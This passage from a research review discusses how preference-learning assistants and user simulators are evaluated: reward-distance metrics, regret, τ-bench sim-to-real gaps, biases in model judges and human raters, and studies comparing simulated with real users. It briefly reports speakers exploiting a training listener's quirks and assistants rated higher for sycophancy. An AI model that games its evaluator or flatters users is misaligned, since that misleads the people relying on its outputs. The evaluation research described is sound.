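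*STARC* (2023) proved that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the total reward available. EPIC's guarantee depends on the overall size of the rewards, which can be large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proved that a small STARC distance, the replacement for EPIC, is necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss. This guarantee covers one environment at a time, so it does not extend to an agent that moves to a new one.

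Choice accuracy avoids the problem of scale because it depends only on what the agent picks. Lin and colleagues measured it on new sets of flights. The result depends on the sets, because almost any estimate will pick a flight that is best on every feature, while a tiny error can change the pick when two flights are nearly tied. Good choices also don't prove that the agent has the right beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, the accuracy of the beliefs that probes found inside a model did not predict how closely its choice probabilities matched those of the exact Bayesian assistant.

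Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, whereas regret measures how much reward each one loses. An assistant that makes ten mistakes in 100 bookings, each losing 0.05, has a total regret of 0.5. One that makes five mistakes, each losing 1, is more accurate but has a total regret of 5. Average regret can still be low despite a rare disaster, so the theoretical work often uses worst-case regret. All these measures of true reward require knowing the reward function, so they work best when the experimenter wrote it.

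### Unseen listeners and hidden rewards

Testing a speaker with a listener it didn't train with can reveal that it exploits its training listener's quirks, as happened in the experiment by Wang, White and colleagues. But a good result is weaker evidence against such exploitation if both listeners make the same mistakes.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured this overlap in six language models that answered survey questions as people from 12 countries. All six shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Disagreement between models can't reveal a shared error, because they are all wrong in the same direction. But about two thirds of the shared part was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared two countries. This suggests that simulations may be better at comparing two assistants than at measuring how good either one is, though the study used survey answers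 rather than conversations.

A gap between observed and hidden reward is hard to interpret unless researchers track both throughout training, because hidden reward may have risen too, as it did in Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds.

The hidden reward can also be wrong. τ-bench, a test for customer service agents, counts a task as successful only if the final database matches an expected result. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers and judge the results. Of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, people considered 70.6% successful, and of those it marked as successes, they considered 33% failures or only partial successes. Some of these judgements may be mistaken, and audits have found faults in the tasks and scoring of the τ-bench version used. Still, disagreement this large makes a high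 score weak evidence that customers got what they wanted.

### Model judges and human ratings

When no formula can score a conversation, researchers often ask a language model to rate it. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, compared with ratings from the people who had talked to it. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

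*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports better results. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which people got help with mathematics or with writing a document. GPT-4o's ratings of these conversations, averaged within each of 27 groups, had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with people's ratings. The two findings are compatible because a constant error doesn't change a correlation. A judge that gives every assistant two extra points will still rank them correctly.

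A model's ranking can also depend on irrelevant details, such as the order in which options appear. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had 530 people each compare four assistants, then had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the same conversations. The assistants appeared in random order, but GPT-4o ranked the one shown first as best in 34% of trials and the one shown last in 15%. People's choices were much more even, at 23% to 29% for each position.

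Human ratings measure approval, and they are noisy even for that. When participants in PRISM-X both rated and ranked assistants, the two methods gave the same favourite in 69% of trials. In *SimulatorArena*, when two people had used the same assistant for the same document topic, their ratings of it differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale in 42% of cases.

Averaging over many people reduces noise but not a bias they share. In PRISM-X, an extra 100 characters in an assistant's first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose that assistant. Assistants that a language model scored as more sycophantic also got higher ratings, even after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. These are correlations, and longer replies may sometimes be more useful. But a researcher who sees only the ratings cannot tell whether people rated an assistant highly because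 it helped them or because it flattered them.

### Judging a simulator by the assistant it trains

User simulators often replace people in training and testing, so it matters whether they behave like people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, propose judging a simulator by how much people like the assistant it helps to train.

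The researchers trained copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and changed only the user simulator. Most of the simulators were a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to play a user. One version wrote the user's whole side of the conversation, another started from a real user's first message, and a third was given a personality, such as being impatient. The remaining simulator was the same 14-billion-parameter model after training on real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

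Each simulator had a goal that the assistant could not see. After up to five turns, two language models that could see the goal scored the conversation, and the score became the assistant's reward. The researchers then tested the assistants in three ways. One test used WildBench, in which an assistant writes the last reply in a real conversation and language models check it against a list of requirements. Another used a new simulator, trained on more recent WildChat conversations. In the third, 283 people chose a writing topic from a list, talked to two assistants side by side, and picked the better reply at each turn.

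| Simulator used in training | WildBench wins against the untrained assistant | Score with the new simulator (out of 100) | Human preference over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.1 | – |
| Role-play | 55.4% | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 59.9% | 74.7 | – |
| Role-play with a personality | 61.3% | 76.8 | – |
| Trained on real users' messages | 68.4% | 82.8 | 58.1% |

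People showed no clear preference between the assistant trained with the basic role-player and the untrained one (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator to the untrained assistant, and also to the role-play one, in 57.3% of comparisons. A test with the basic role-player would not have shown this difference, because both trained assistants scored about 88.6 with it. Using a 32-billion-parameter simulator raised the WildBench win rate from 68.4% to 75.0% when the simulator was trained on real messages, but did not raise it significantly when the simulator was a role-player with a personality.

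The human test included only the most basic role-player, so it's unclear how people would have judged the assistants trained with the better ones. It also measured which reply people preferred, not whether they ended up with a better document.

Role-playing simulators can apparently be useful. CollabLLM trained with one and still saved real users time. This may be because its reward included a comparison with a finished reference document, whereas Suh and colleagues relied entirely on model judges. But the two studies also used different assistants and simulators, so this is only a guess.

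### How simulated users differ from real ones

Other studies directly compare simulated users with people. In the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, the same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers made the tasks easier by being polite and giving full details early. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

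They also scored 31 simulators out of 100 for overall similarity to people. The best reached 76, while different groups of people averaged 93 when compared with each other. UserLM-8B, which also learned from WildChat users, scored 62, below many models that were only told to play a customer. This seems to conflict with the success of the WildChat simulator in the study by Suh and colleagues. The results probably differ because a τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions about orders and policies, while the other study used open conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which trained simulators often act more like people but are harder to adapt to a new role.

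The choice of simulator can also affect a benchmark result. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that the same agent succeeded in 67.0% of retail tasks with one simulator and 75.9% with another. They then compared the agent's success rates with simulated and real users at each level of task difficulty. For US participants, the rates differed by an average of 15 percentage points. The difference was 12 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

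Part of the 15 points may come from the method. The researchers grouped tasks by their success rate in five simulated runs, then used those same runs in the comparison. Some tasks will have failed all five times partly by bad luck, so even a perfect simulator would appear to underestimate success on the hardest group. This doesn't explain the difference between dialects, because the simulated results were the same for both.

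More detail about the user can make a simulator more accurate. In *SimulatorArena*, adding a profile of each person raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. But the researchers extracted each profile from the human conversation that the simulator was meant to reproduce. The simulator could well be less accurate for new users, whose conversations nobody has seen.

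A simulator can also be right on average but wrong about individuals. Kirk and colleagues found that their simulated participants ranked the four assistants in the same order as people did overall, but picked the matching person's favourite only 32% of the time, or 40% when they read that person's own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes how such averages can mislead. If half of a simulator's conversations sound natural but drift off the task, and the other half stay on the task but sound artificial, both averages may improve even though no conversation is usable. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) therefore recommends also comparing each simulated user with the particular person it represents.

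Simulators can also react to the wrong things. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, looked at WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's stated opinion. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A GPT-based simulator continuing the same conversations pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It responded mainly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes disputed the opinion it was supposed to hold. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude were closer to real users in how sensitive they were to disagreement.

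Language models did all the labelling in Huang's study, so the exact rates are uncertain. The pattern still matters for tests of sycophancy, because a simulator that objects mainly to errors tests whether an assistant can accept a correction, but rarely whether it will give up a correct answer under pressure.

### Goals that somebody else assigned

The people in both τ-bench studies were role-playing. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, objects that such studies give participants both a task and the willingness to act on it. For example, someone told to book a flight never has to decide whether the trip is worth taking.

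Chen instead used conversations between a sales program and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, with payment records to show who bought. A simulator read each conversation up to a certain point and wrote the customer's next message. Its messages closely matched those of eventual buyers. Among people who did not buy, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest made it less eager on average, but it then became inaccurate for buyers instead.

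Assigned goals at least provide a correct answer to score against. Chen's payment records show who bought something, but not whether the purchase was good for them.

Assigned goals cannot test how an assistant handles uncertain or changing wishes. A traveller might ask for the cheapest flight, see that it leaves at 5 a.m. and book a more expensive one. If an experimenter had assigned how much price and departure time mattered, we could check whether the first request misdescribed those priorities. With a real traveller, the request may have poorly described a settled preference, or the preference may have formed when the traveller saw the departure time. The conversation would look the same either way. In the first case, the assistant should improve its estimate of the preference, and in the second, it should also consider how the options it shows will influence what the traveller wants.

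Some designs fall between the two extremes. Suh and colleagues let people choose a topic and answer questions about it before writing, so they would care more about the result. Ellis and Huang checked predictions against people's own later choices, though those choices can also be inconsistent.

In 2025, Kirk and colleagues looked for change over a longer period by showing people their own 2023 statements about how AI should behave. Although 92% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences, 47% edited it when given the chance. Broad preferences seem fairly stable, but people may also tend to agree with their own words. Even a stable general preference doesn't show what someone wants from a particular conversation.

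The table compares the main kinds of evidence. None combines a known goal, a human listener, a deliberately wrong human model and real stakes.

| Kind of evidence | Is the goal known? | Is the listener human? | Is the human model deliberately wrong? | Are the stakes real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and simulated partners | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |
| People advising with an assigned goal | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes, as with a wrong horizon | Small bonuses at most |
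| People stating their own preferences (Ellis and Huang) | No, only later choices | No | No | Yes, small sums |
| Tests of language models | Yes | No | Rarely | No |
| Speakers trained with a model listener | Yes | In some final tests | Sometimes, with an unseen listener | No |
| Assistants trained with simulated users | Usually | In some final tests | Sometimes, with an unseen simulator | No |
| Chatbots trained on real users' reactions | No | Yes | No | Yes |
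| Assistants that keep the goal uncertain | Usually | No, the assistant listens | Sometimes, as in Minecraft | No |
| Comparisons of simulated and real users | Only with assigned tasks | Yes | No | Only in records of real use |
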